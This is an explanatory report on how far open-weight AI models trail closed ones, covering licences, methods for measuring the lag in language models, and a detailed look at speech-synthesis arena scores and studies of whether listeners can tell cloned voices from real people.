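# The gap between open and closed AI models in speech synthesis, image generation and code

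## What is an open model, and how is its distance from the frontier measured?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Many developers do not publish the weights and instead sell access through an online service, their own or a partner's, which runs the model on customers' requests and returns the answers. A model available only in this way, such as Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. Other developers put the weights online, so that anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. These are open-weight models, or open models for short.

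Closed models have usually been better than open ones. The size of the gap matters to buyers, who may prefer to keep their data on their own machines. It also matters to governments, because a developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that other people have already copied. If open models trail by a year, a dangerous new ability is available only through the developer's service for about a year, which leaves time to prepare for its spread, while a gap of two months leaves hardly any.

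Estimates from 2026 put the best open language models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of the spread comes from differences in which tests people choose and how they decide when the lag begins and ends.

### Open weights and open source

A user who has only a model's weights can run and change the model but learns little about how the developer made it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more before it calls an AI system open source. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person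 to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot share if it describes them, including where they came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them.

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the American research institute Ai2, is a fully open-source release. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post by a member of the team, the weights came with the full training data, the code, the training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model from intermediate stages of training. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) explains that open weights let people use and adapt a model, while the data and code let them study how it works. FLUX.2 dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, is open-weight only. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records a download page for the weights but no list of data sources.

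Fully open-source models tend to be small. The larger of the two Olmo 3 models has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Large open-weight models like Kimi K3 are the open models nearest the frontier (the best publicly available performance at a given date), and nearly all estimates of the distance to the frontier are for these models.

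### Why the licence matters

Weights come with a licence that sets out what people who download them may lawfully do. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* announces a family of small image models under two licences. The version with 4 billion parameters carries Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone use the model, alter it and build a paid product on it. The stronger version, with 9 billion parameters, carries the company's own non-commercial licence. A hobbyist can use either, but a design firm that wants to build a product on the family has free use of only the weaker model. The firm is therefore further from the frontier than the hobbyist, though both can download the same files.

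Some developers write custom licences that fall between these two. Moonshot AI lets people use, modify and sell Kimi K3, but sets conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds 20 million US dollars over any 12 consecutive months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the earlier Kimi K2 licence had only the display rule, and that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

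The clause about selling access matters in practice because most people who want to use K3 will rent it from a hosting company, the kind of business the clause covers. The K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, whereas the small FLUX.2 model fits in about 13 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card. Seven providers were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Estimates of the lag mostly ignore differences in license terms. The October 2025 estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, covers open-weight models as a group, although the underlying data have separate labels for unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial weights.

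### What makes a domain narrow

A generative model produces new material, such as text, sound or pictures. A generative domain is narrow when requests and results have a fixed form and each request is mostly independent of the others. Speech synthesis is the clearest case. The model turns a sentence into a recording, which a listener can judge in a few seconds without knowing anything about the subject. Image generation is nearly as narrow, although producing a labelled diagram or a particular historical scene requires some knowledge of the world.

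Coding requires general abilities, even though the output is only code. To fix a fault in a large program, a model has to read many files, work out what the program is for, plan a change and check that it works. This is why the strongest coding models are general language models. The gap between open and closed models in coding should therefore resemble the gap for language models in general more than the gaps in speech synthesis and image generation do.

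How people evaluate a model depends on the domain. A computer can run code and check the result, but no automated check can settle whether a voice sounds natural or a picture looks good, so the usual evidence for speech and image models is human preference.

### Level gap and lag

Plotting the best closed score and the best open score against time gives two rising lines, usually with the closed one on top. The vertical distance between them on a given date is the level gap, in points. The horizontal distance at a given score is the lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching that score and an open model reaching it.

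The time lag and the level gap can move in opposite directions, because the lag is roughly the gap divided by how fast the frontier was advancing. A 10-point gap is a lag of ten months if the frontier gains one point a month, but only five months if it gains two. When progress is fast, open models can therefore be further behind in quality but closer in time.

A lag can also be measured backward or forward in time. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where open models are now. The forward-looking lag is how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. People planning defences need the forward-looking lag because it tells them how long only closed models will have a capability. But nobody can observe it until open models have caught up, so any earlier figure depends on a forecast, such as the claim that catch-up time halves with each era. Averaging the forward-looking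 lags that have already ended would make the recent lag look too short, because the only recent closed models included would be those that open models matched quickly. For these reasons, most published figures are backward-looking. They equal the forward-looking lag only if open models keep catching up at the same pace.

### Scores from votes

For speech and images the standard instrument is the arena, a website where visitors compare the outputs of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. From the votes the site computes an Elo score for each model, a kind of rating that chess players have long used. The difference between two ratings, d, gives the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win against the other:

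P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so P is 1/1.56, or 64%. With a lead of 300 points, 10^(−0.75) is about 0.18, so P is 1/1.18, or 85%. A lead of 20 points means 53% of votes, which is hard to distinguish from an even split without a large number of votes.

Only the difference between two Elo ratings is meaningful, and it measures how often people prefer one model's output to the other's, not how strongly. A voice that is slightly better in every sentence could win 85% of votes, and so could one that is far better in most sentences and worse in a few. The ratings also depend on what visitors ask for and what they like. A gap in Elo points therefore reflects the preferences and requests of a particular group of people, which makes it useful for assessing a product for the public but a less reliable basis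 for claims about capability.

### Timing the catch-up

When a test has a fixed scale, one can directly measure how long open models take to match a closed model's score. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) does this for 17 benchmarks, each a fixed set of problems with a score. On most of them, it sets a threshold at every 5 percentage points and measures the time from when a closed model first passes each threshold to when an open model first does. Each measurement is one data point, dated to the open model's release.

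On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, meaning a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It passed several thresholds on various benchmarks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with open weights on 20 January 2025, and R1 passed several of the same thresholds. The lag for those thresholds was therefore 130 days, or about 4.3 months. A backward-looking analysis assigns this lag to January 2025, while a forward-looking analysis assigns it to September 2024. If a closed model had passed a threshold that R1 did not reach, the lag for that threshold was still growing and was not yet included in the measurement.

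The method requires every important model to have been tested on every benchmark, but many have not been. For each threshold, someone therefore has to judge whether an untested model would probably have passed it first, and discard the data point if that would change the result much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the human authors overruled some of them, always to include a data point. When the same two models are compared at several thresholds of one benchmark, the pair counts only once. The analysis used about 110 data points. The reasons for each decision are public, but the result depends on a good deal of judgement.

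### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while. Epoch AI explains that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, good and extremely good ones both score 100%, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between. Item response theory, a statistical method familiar from school examinations, deals with this by estimating the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fixed the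 scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models connect the tests they did take. The Elo formula uses the same curve, with an opponent in place of the test.

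### How far behind open models are overall

Epoch AI applies this method to a different scale, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025 it reported that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of about 3 months since January 2023. Its note on methods gives the lag as 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the gap in scores as 7 ECI points.

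The lag has varied widely around the average. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led open models for about 14 months, until DeepSeek-V2 matched it. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was rated equal to the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for a short time there was no lag. The lag returned when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of 4 months and a level gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. This does not establish that open models fell a month further behind, because 4 months is well within the October interval, the earlier figure covers nearly three years and the later one five months, and Epoch AI changed its procedure. In October it measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each score. In May it took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the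 closed frontier was not significantly better than that model.

*How far behind are open models?* finds longer lags, which differ between public and private benchmarks. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. The problems in private, or held-out, benchmarks are unpublished, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. On both sets, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Because the two sets have no benchmark in common, their agreement is decent evidence that the growth is real.

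The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, another scale based on item response theory. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka also calculated how far earlier open models lagged on the day their weights came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The R1 figure matches the 4.3 months from threshold crossing, which is reassuring because the two calculations use different scores.

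### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about which date to count from. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI score of 151.60 in Epoch AI's data. That is between the scores of two closed models, GPT-5 (150.00, released 7 August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45, released 18 November 2025). Threshold crossing with a mark at 150 counts from GPT-5's release and gives a lag of 8.4 months. Counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that scored above Kimi K2.6, gives 5 months. Threshold crossing gives the longer lag because it measures the age of every gap that an open model closes, including old ones. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one test, and one of its authors replied that the model itself was closer to the frontier than that, but the gap it closed was about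 ten months old.

The measured lag also depends on how near-ties are treated. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamplings of the benchmark scores, and it counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this lenient rule the lag was 4 months. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to 6 months, which is at the top of the range for public tests in the 17-benchmark analysis. The two studies therefore nearly agree about public tests when their rules are similar.

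The lag also depends on the date of measurement. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 had changed. An average over every day, like Epoch AI's in May, includes the wait for the next open release, whereas a list of lags on release days leaves it out. The release date can also be ambiguous. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, so for twelve days it was a closed model whose weights Moonshot had promised to release.

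Two scales from the same firm can place the same model differently. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported an Artificial Analysis score of 55 for the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and two other leading closed models scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. On the Progress Index, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro had only drawn level with Fable 5.1. When the leading models' scores are this close, even a two-point difference can move the matching date by months.

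None of this explains why open models lag nearly twice as far on private tests as on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that their developers raise scores on public benchmarks more than closed developers do, either by not filtering the problems out of their training data or by tuning their models to the tests. Epoch AI also considers this plausible and warns that its own estimate may understate the true gap as a result. If so, the longer lag is more accurate. The paper also speculates that the lag on real work could be longer still, because large closed laboratories have more business customers and learn from what those customers do.

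However, several known flaws in the private tests would also lengthen the lag measured on them. One is that some people who run private benchmarks, to keep their problems secret, test open Chinese models through third-party hosting companies that promise not to retain data. These hosts sometimes run a model with subtle, hard-to-detect faults that lower its scores. Closed models don't have this problem because they run on their developers' own services. Nobody has measured how much of the lag this problem accounts for.

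Leaked test problems could also distort the measured lag, and on four of the eight private benchmarks they would favour closed models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that supplies two of the benchmarks, and has access to most of the problems. The testers of ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles, send the puzzles to the developer's servers whenever they test a closed model. If either kind of exposure raised closed models' scores, those models passed the thresholds too early, and the lag looks longer than it is.

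Self-reported scores mostly affect the results on public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, about 70% of the scores come from developers' own reports, with varying test conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the analysis relies on self-reported scores for every case of an open model first crossing a score threshold. Developers can pick the settings that suit their model, so these scores can make open models appear to reach a threshold too early and make the measured lag on public benchmarks too short. Adding scores from other sources doesn't solve the problem. A reader suggested including US government test results for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on one of the ARC-AGI sets, but the government testers had used a different setup from the one used for the other scores.

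Luck also tends to make the measured lag too long. Any test score is partly chance, and the first model to pass a threshold is more likely than most to have scored above its true ability. If ten closed models and two open ones all belong just below the 50% mark on some test, one of the ten will probably pass it, and there is a fair chance that neither of the two will. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so the lucky first crossing tends to come earlier on the closed side. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A scale like the ECI, which combines all of a model's scores, could help to estimate the effect, but *How far behind are open models?* does not correct for it.

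There are reasons to think the 8–10 month estimate is too long and the 4–6 month estimate too short, but nobody has measured by how much. The private figure still deserves more weight for judging how well a model handles new problems, because the suspected fault in the public figure is training to the test, which would make scores a poor guide to that ability. All the estimates leave out unreleased models, so they measure the distance between open models and what the public can use. The distance to the best models in existence is larger by an unknown amount.

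Using a single figure for all of AI also means treating capability as one quantity. Ho and colleagues did this for simplicity, then checked where the assumption failed. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that involves images, while Google's did the opposite. The lag of open models may also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of 4 months for general capability in May 2026. It gives about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture in September, and 6–7 months for cybersecurity skills in October. These are all tests of general-purpose language models. Speech and image generators are mostly separate systems, often from different companies, and the overall figures don't include them.

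## Has the gap closed in speech synthesis?

Open speech models have come much closer to closed ones since 2023, but they have not caught up. At the start of August 2026, scores on the Artificial Analysis speech arena implied that listeners would choose the best closed model over the best open one about 65% of the time. That difference may hardly matter for reading a news article aloud, but it matters more for expressive speech. In a controlled test from 2025, open models were well behind closed ones at passing for a real person.

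### How text becomes speech

A digital recording stores a sound wave as a list of numbers, typically 24,000 or more for each second of speech. Most text-to-speech (TTS) models first turn text into a compact description of the sound, and then turn that description into the list of numbers, called a waveform.

In one common design, the description is a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A second network, called a vocoder, converts the chart into a waveform. Many newer models use audio tokens instead. A codec, a network trained to compress and restore recordings, replaces each short slice of sound with entries from a fixed list. This makes speech a string of symbols, much like text, so a language model can learn to predict the next audio token from the written sentence and the tokens before it. The codec then turns the string back into sound. *Fish-Speech*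 (2024) describes an open system that uses a language model for speech. Its developer, Fish Audio, also made the open model that led the arena in August 2026.

Voice cloning means generating speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. The model takes the sample as an extra input, either as audio tokens or as a list of numbers that summarises the voice. This needs no further training, so it can take seconds. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* that Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS can clone a voice from a 30-second sample. Google requires customers to get the speaker's consent and adds an inaudible watermark to the output. A developer has no practical way to enforce such conditions on someone who runs downloaded weights.

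### What the tests measure

The traditional measure is the mean opinion score. Listeners rate recordings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the score is the average. Ratings depend on what else the listeners hear, so scores from separate tests are hard to compare. Researchers often ask for direct comparisons instead. In a comparative test (CMOS), listeners say how much better or worse one recording is than another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. In a MUSHRA test, they rate several versions of the same sentence from 0 to 100, with a human recording as the reference.

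Two automatic measures need no listeners. For the word error rate, a speech recogniser transcribes the synthetic speech and a program counts the mistakes:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript, and N is the number of words in the original text. Speaker similarity measures how closely a cloned voice matches the original. A network that recognises speakers turns each voice into a list of numbers, and the score is the similarity between the two lists.

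Speech can be accurate and still sound dull or mechanical. In *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026), the closed model Speech-02-HD, from the Chinese company MiniMax, has a word error rate of 6.8%, compared with 8.2% for Fish Audio S2. Yet S2 won 82% of its comparisons with a reference system, while Speech-02-HD won 41%. *TTSDS2* (2025) checked 16 automatic measures against listening tests of 20 text-to-speech systems. Only the paper's own measure had a correlation above 0.5 with the listening tests in every case, and its average was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

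Listeners' votes are therefore still the best evidence. The longest public record of votes on current models comes from the Artificial Analysis arena, where voters cannot declare a tie. According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, most votes come from a paid panel, and the panelists for the English tests are native speakers living in the United States or Britain. The firm sets one model's score at 1,000 and scores the others relative to it.

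The arena has two versions. In the Controlled Voice Arena, every model clones the same eight English voices. In the main arena, each model uses voices its developer offers, and if an open model comes without any, the firm supplies recordings of professional actors for it to clone. The scores below are from the main arena, so some of the gap may come from the choice of voices.

### The open releases

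Tortoise, which the programmer James Betker released in 2022, was an early sign that the methods behind language models could produce convincing speech, although it was very slow. StyleTTS 2 followed in June 2023. By then companies were selling better voices. ElevenLabs, which specialises in synthetic speech, released its Multilingual v2 model in August 2023, and OpenAI released TTS-1 HD that November.

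All but Tortoise are still in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, where in August 2026 StyleTTS 2 scored 884, Multilingual v2 1,097 and TTS-1 HD 1,102. At those scores, listeners would be expected to prefer ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 to StyleTTS 2 77% of the time. Other early open models also did poorly in an older arena on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where OpenVoice V2 won a third of its votes and Parler TTS 38% (mrfakename, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024, *TTS Arena (Legacy)*).

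Kokoro changed this in January 2025. With only 82 million parameters, it is small enough to run in a web browser, and it scored 1,055. The table below compares it with four later open releases, using the August 2026 scores.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro v1.0 | January 2025 | 82 million | Apache 2.0, permissive | 1,055 |
| Chatterbox (Resemble AI) | May 2025 | 0.5 billion | MIT, permissive | 1,012 |
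| Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba) | January 2026 | 0.9 billion in the small version | Apache 2.0, permissive | 915 |
| Voxtral TTS (Mistral) | March 2026 | 4 billion | Non-commercial | 1,070 |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | March 2026 | about 4 billion | Commercial use needs a separate licence | 1,123 |

Larger or newer models do not always score higher. Qwen3-TTS is ten times as large as Kokoro and a year newer, but it scored 140 points lower. Voxtral TTS only matched Studio, a closed Google model from February 2023. Of the five, only Fish Audio S2 Pro was a clear advance, scoring higher than every closed model in the table released before October 2025.

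A company that wants to build a product without negotiating a licence cannot use the two best models in this table. Its best choice of the five is Kokoro, which is 174 points behind the closed leader.

Developers also keep some of their better models closed. Resemble AI's closed Chatterbox HD scored 1,085, 73 points more than the downloadable Chatterbox. Fish Audio S2.1 Pro, from June 2026, scored 1,139, but Artificial Analysis still listed the older S2 Pro as the best open model. *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) reported that Voxtral 3, from October 2026, is the first Voxtral without downloadable weights.

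Fish Audio did the opposite that month, releasing the weights of Drama 3, a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. It covers 83 languages and needs 37 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than a high-end consumer card holds. Commercial use is free only for companies with revenue under $500,000 a year. If independent listeners rate Drama 3 well above S2 Pro, the August comparison between open and closed models will be out of date.

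### Is the gap shrinking?

Kokoro was still the highest-rated open model in the copy of the arena rankings that Magic Hour (2026) published on 7 April. Fish Audio S2 Pro had come out in March, but a new model has to collect votes before it appears. Later that spring, S2 Pro was rated 1,121 and the closed leader, Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, was rated 1,208. Under the Elo formula, the closed model would be expected to win 62% of votes between the two with that 87-point gap.

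In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Alibaba's closed Fun-Realtime-TTS first, with a score of 1,224. S2 Pro scored 1,117 and Kokoro 1,066, so the leader would be expected to win 65% of votes against S2 Pro and 71% against Kokoro. By the start of August, Speechify's Simba 3.2 led with 1,229. It was 106 points ahead of S2 Pro, which again means about 65% of votes. Both scores have margins of error of around 15 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 62% to 67%.

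S2 Pro ranked 11th in May, according to OfflineTTS's *TTS Arena Leaderboard 2026* (2026), and 20th in August. Its score barely changed, but it fell in the ranking because developers kept releasing better closed models.

OfflineTTS, a site that promotes Kokoro, calculated that the gap had shrunk steadily from 223 points in 2023 to 81 in early 2026, and predicted that an open model could reach the top ten within a year. However, it assigned some models to the wrong period. It used Kokoro as the best open model of mid-2025 and MiniMax's Speech 2.6 HD as the best closed model of early 2025, but Artificial Analysis dates Kokoro to January 2025 and Speech 2.6 HD to October. The release dates and scores in the August 2026 table give a different history.

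| Date | Best closed model | Best open model | Level gap | Closed model's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | TTS-1 HD, 1,102 | XTTS v2, 914 | 188 | 75% |
| January 2025 | TTS-1 HD, 1,102 | Kokoro, 1,055 | 47 | 57% |
| January 2026 | Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, 1,196 | Kokoro, 1,055 | 141 | 69% |
| March 2026 | Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, 1,196 | Fish Audio S2 Pro, 1,123 | 73 | 60% |
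| July 2026 | Simba 3.2, 1,229 | Fish Audio S2 Pro, 1,123 | 106 | 65% |

On these figures, the gap was smallest at the beginning of 2025. Closed models had hardly improved for more than a year, and Kokoro almost caught up with them. Then closed models improved quickly, and the gap tripled within a year. S2 Pro halved the gap, but it then grew again.

The gap looks more favourable to open models when measured in time. A closed model had passed Kokoro's score 23 months before Kokoro came out. For S2 Pro, the lag was five months, counting from Speech 2.6 HD. But as of August, Artificial Analysis listed no better open model, and the best closed models had been above S2 Pro's score for nine or ten months. That is at least as long as most estimates of the lag for language models, even though speech is a much narrower task.

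These calculations are less reliable because the table omits models that Artificial Analysis no longer lists. Fun-Realtime-TTS, the leader in June, had disappeared by August. So had Realtime TTS 1.5 Max's predecessor, Inworld TTS 1 Max, which Artificial Analysis had rated at 1,165 in the spring. If Inworld TTS 1 Max came out before October 2025, S2 Pro lagged by more than five months at release, and the gap in late 2025 was larger than it appears from the remaining models.

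### Why developers' own tests look better

Fish Audio reports far better results for its own model than the model achieved in the arena. The win rates in the company's technical report would put S2 about 325 Elo points ahead of Speech-02-HD, but in the arena S2 Pro was only 14 points ahead.

One reason is that the benchmark in the report uses an AI model to pick the winner, while the arena uses people. The benchmark also concentrates on difficult material such as strong emotions, foreign words, and sounds like laughter and sighs, whereas the arena includes many ordinary customer-service and assistant prompts. A model that handles laughter well can gain a large advantage on the difficult material and almost none on the ordinary prompts.

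Fish Audio also ran a blind test with human judges. OkMiku's *Inworld passed Eleven v3 on naturalness* (2026) describes it as a ten-day experiment with more than 5,000 pairs of recordings from real customer use. S2 Pro came first, ahead of models from ElevenLabs, Inworld and MiniMax, with a score nearly 1.7 times the runner-up's. If each model's chance of winning a vote is proportional to its score, S2 Pro would beat the runner-up in 63% of votes. The arena scores from May imply that it would win only 39% of votes against Inworld's best model.

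The choice of voters and scripts probably explains this result. If the test ran on Fish Audio's own service, its voters had already chosen that company's voices and were judging scripts they had written for them. The result would then be relevant to Fish Audio's customers but a poor guide to how other people would choose. OkMiku, which sells voice cloning, points out that arenas have biases too, and argues that Inworld tuned its model for the short conversational clips that arena voters hear. The arena is still better evidence for comparing open and closed models, because no competitor chose the opponents, texts or judges.

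### Can listeners tell a clone from a person?

A preference test cannot show whether a voice would pass for a real one. *The State Of TTS* (Srinivasa Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by playing single recordings to listeners, who had to say whether each was a human or a machine. The human fooling rate is the percentage of "human" answers. The 135 participants, all native speakers of American English, gave more than 30,300 ratings. At least 30 people rated each system in each experiment, on 30 sentences.

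Real recordings do not score 100% on this test, because listeners who expect fakes sometimes reject a real voice, so a system's score is best compared with the score for real speech. In the main experiment, the systems cloned the voices of two professional actors from a collection of expressive, conversational recordings.

| Voice | Type | Judged human | MUSHRA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | Closed | 71.5% | 85.4 |
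| Real recordings | Human | 70.7% | 74.8 |
| ElevenLabs | Closed | 69.9% | 80.4 |
| F5-TTS | Open | 50.3% | 70.8 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Open | 44.6% | 68.2 |
| XTTS | Open | 41.8% | 76.6 |
| StyleTTS 2 | Open | 38.6% | 71.2 |
| VoiceCraft | Open | 30.5% | 49.0 |

The margins of error are a little over 4 percentage points, so the two closed systems were indistinguishable from real speech in this test, and every open one fell clearly short. Quality ratings, given in the last column, can be misleading. Listeners gave XTTS a higher MUSHRA score than the real recordings but took it for a human much less often.

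Claims of human parity failed in the same way. StyleTTS 2 reported that listeners slightly preferred its speech to human recordings in a comparative test (CMOS) on LJSpeech, a popular collection of a single reader's voice. Srinivasa Varadhan and colleagues used the same collection and found that listeners judged the model's speech to be human 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the real reader. They suggest that in a preference test people favor speech that resembles the reference and overlook small digital flaws. Many of the standard reference recordings are also rather monotonous, which makes them easy to match.

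In a smaller experiment, 15 raters also said what made each voice sound artificial. For open models, they most often cited a digital sound quality, which they reported 36% of the time, compared with 9% for closed models and 7% for real people. Unnatural pauses and flat delivery came next. Further training on 40 hours of good conversational recordings raised the weakest model, VoiceCraft, from 31% to 43%. The strongest, F5-TTS, gained only two points, which is within the margin of error.

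All five open systems came out before Chatterbox, Voxtral TTS and Fish Audio S2 Pro, so the study shows where open models were around the beginning of 2025. Arena scores allow a rough comparison with newer models. In August 2026, the ElevenLabs models that were on sale in early 2025 scored between 1,081 and 1,098, while XTTS v2 scored 914 and StyleTTS 2 scored 884. S2 Pro scored 1,123, so it may pass for a person as often as those ElevenLabs models did. However, the scores come from preference votes, which the study found to be an unreliable guide to whether a voice passes for a person.

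### Where the averages mislead

A single score combines many abilities, and a system that does well on some may do worse on others. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports tests in which no TTS system ranked in the top five for all eight groups of abilities.

Emotion seems to be a weak point for small open models. In May 2026, Kokoro was 58 points behind Fish Audio S2 Pro on informative texts and 97 points behind on entertainment, which includes dialogue and dramatic reading. OfflineTTS says the gap between open and closed models is also largest for entertainment, though it gives no category scores for closed models. Emotion matters a lot to listeners. In VOICE-H, a test run by the research company Askable Labs (2026), people compare synthetic readings of interview excerpts with each other and with the original recordings. In the English results, emotion and tone accounted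 for 46% of overall preference, naturalness for 35% and accuracy for 19%.

A model's rank can change a lot from one language to another. Pocket TTS, an open model from the French laboratory Kyutai, has 100 million parameters and runs on a laptop. In September 2026, Askable Labs ranked it 11th of 16 voices in English, including the human recording, but sixth in French and fifth in Spanish. Voxtral ranked above it in English, at ninth, but below it in French (ninth) and Spanish (11th). Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.1 Flash, a closed model, came fifth among the models in English that October and 12th in French.

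Many languages are missing from some models altogether. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, a closed model, launched with 130 languages, while the open models Qwen3-TTS and Kokoro support ten and nine. Drama 3, also open, comes much closer with 83, though supporting a language doesn't guarantee good speech in it.

These tests rarely cover long passages. The average VOICE-H text has 645 characters, which takes about 47 seconds to read aloud, and OkMiku describes the arena's clips as short. But small faults add up over an audiobook. In the 2025 deception study, raters noticed skipped or repeated words 7.6% of the time with open models and 0.4% with closed ones. If such faults occur independently, a passage as long as 20 clips would have about a 79% chance of containing at least one with the open models and an 8% chance with the closed ones. Newer open models are probably more reliable, but a short preference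 test would not show by how much. VoiceArena's *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (2026), an analysis of nine leading models in six languages, concludes that reliability is now a bigger problem than naturalness.

A small open model can be ahead on speed. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition* reports that this closed model, a leader in the summer of 2026, produced 16 characters a second, barely faster than ordinary speech at about 14. Simba 3.2 produced 30 and Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 produced 120. Kokoro, a small open model, reaches up to 96 times real time on a graphics card, according to OfflineTTS, or roughly 1,300 characters a second. The figures are not strictly comparable, because those for the closed services include the time to deliver the audio over the internet. Even so, the model with the highest arena score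 may well be the wrong choice for a voice assistant that has to answer at once.

### Is there a human ceiling?

One reason to expect open models to catch up is that the quality of synthetic speech seems to have a natural limit. If a synthetic voice can do no better than sound exactly like a person, a closed model that has reached this point cannot improve further, and open models will eventually match it.

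The period from late 2023 to early 2025 fits this argument well. The best closed score in the August table rose by only 7 points between November 2023 and March 2025, and Kokoro removed three-quarters of the gap. But the best closed score then rose by 120 points in 16 months. ElevenLabs and PlayHT had already matched real speech in the deception test by 2025, yet listeners still preferred newer models by a wide margin, so synthetic voices could evidently keep improving after becoming indistinguishable from a person.

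VOICE-H is a more direct test because it ranks human recordings alongside the models. *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the recordings came second in the first round, behind Gemini 3.1 Flash. By October 2026, after 725 people had made 15,217 comparisons in English, they had fallen to ninth of 18. Seven of the eight models above them led by more than the margin of error. The top four models also beat the human recordings on naturalness alone.

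The human recordings, though, came from ordinary online interviews, some with crackle, traffic or crying babies in the background. Human clips lost 138 of the 180 comparisons in which listeners complained about their sound quality. The speakers also hesitated, and often described upsetting events in a flat voice. Askable Labs plans to use better recordings, and a professional actor in a studio would probably rank higher. Still, people can prefer a synthetic voice to a real one for reasons other than recording quality. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) reports a British study in which voice clones were easier to understand in noise than the people they copied.

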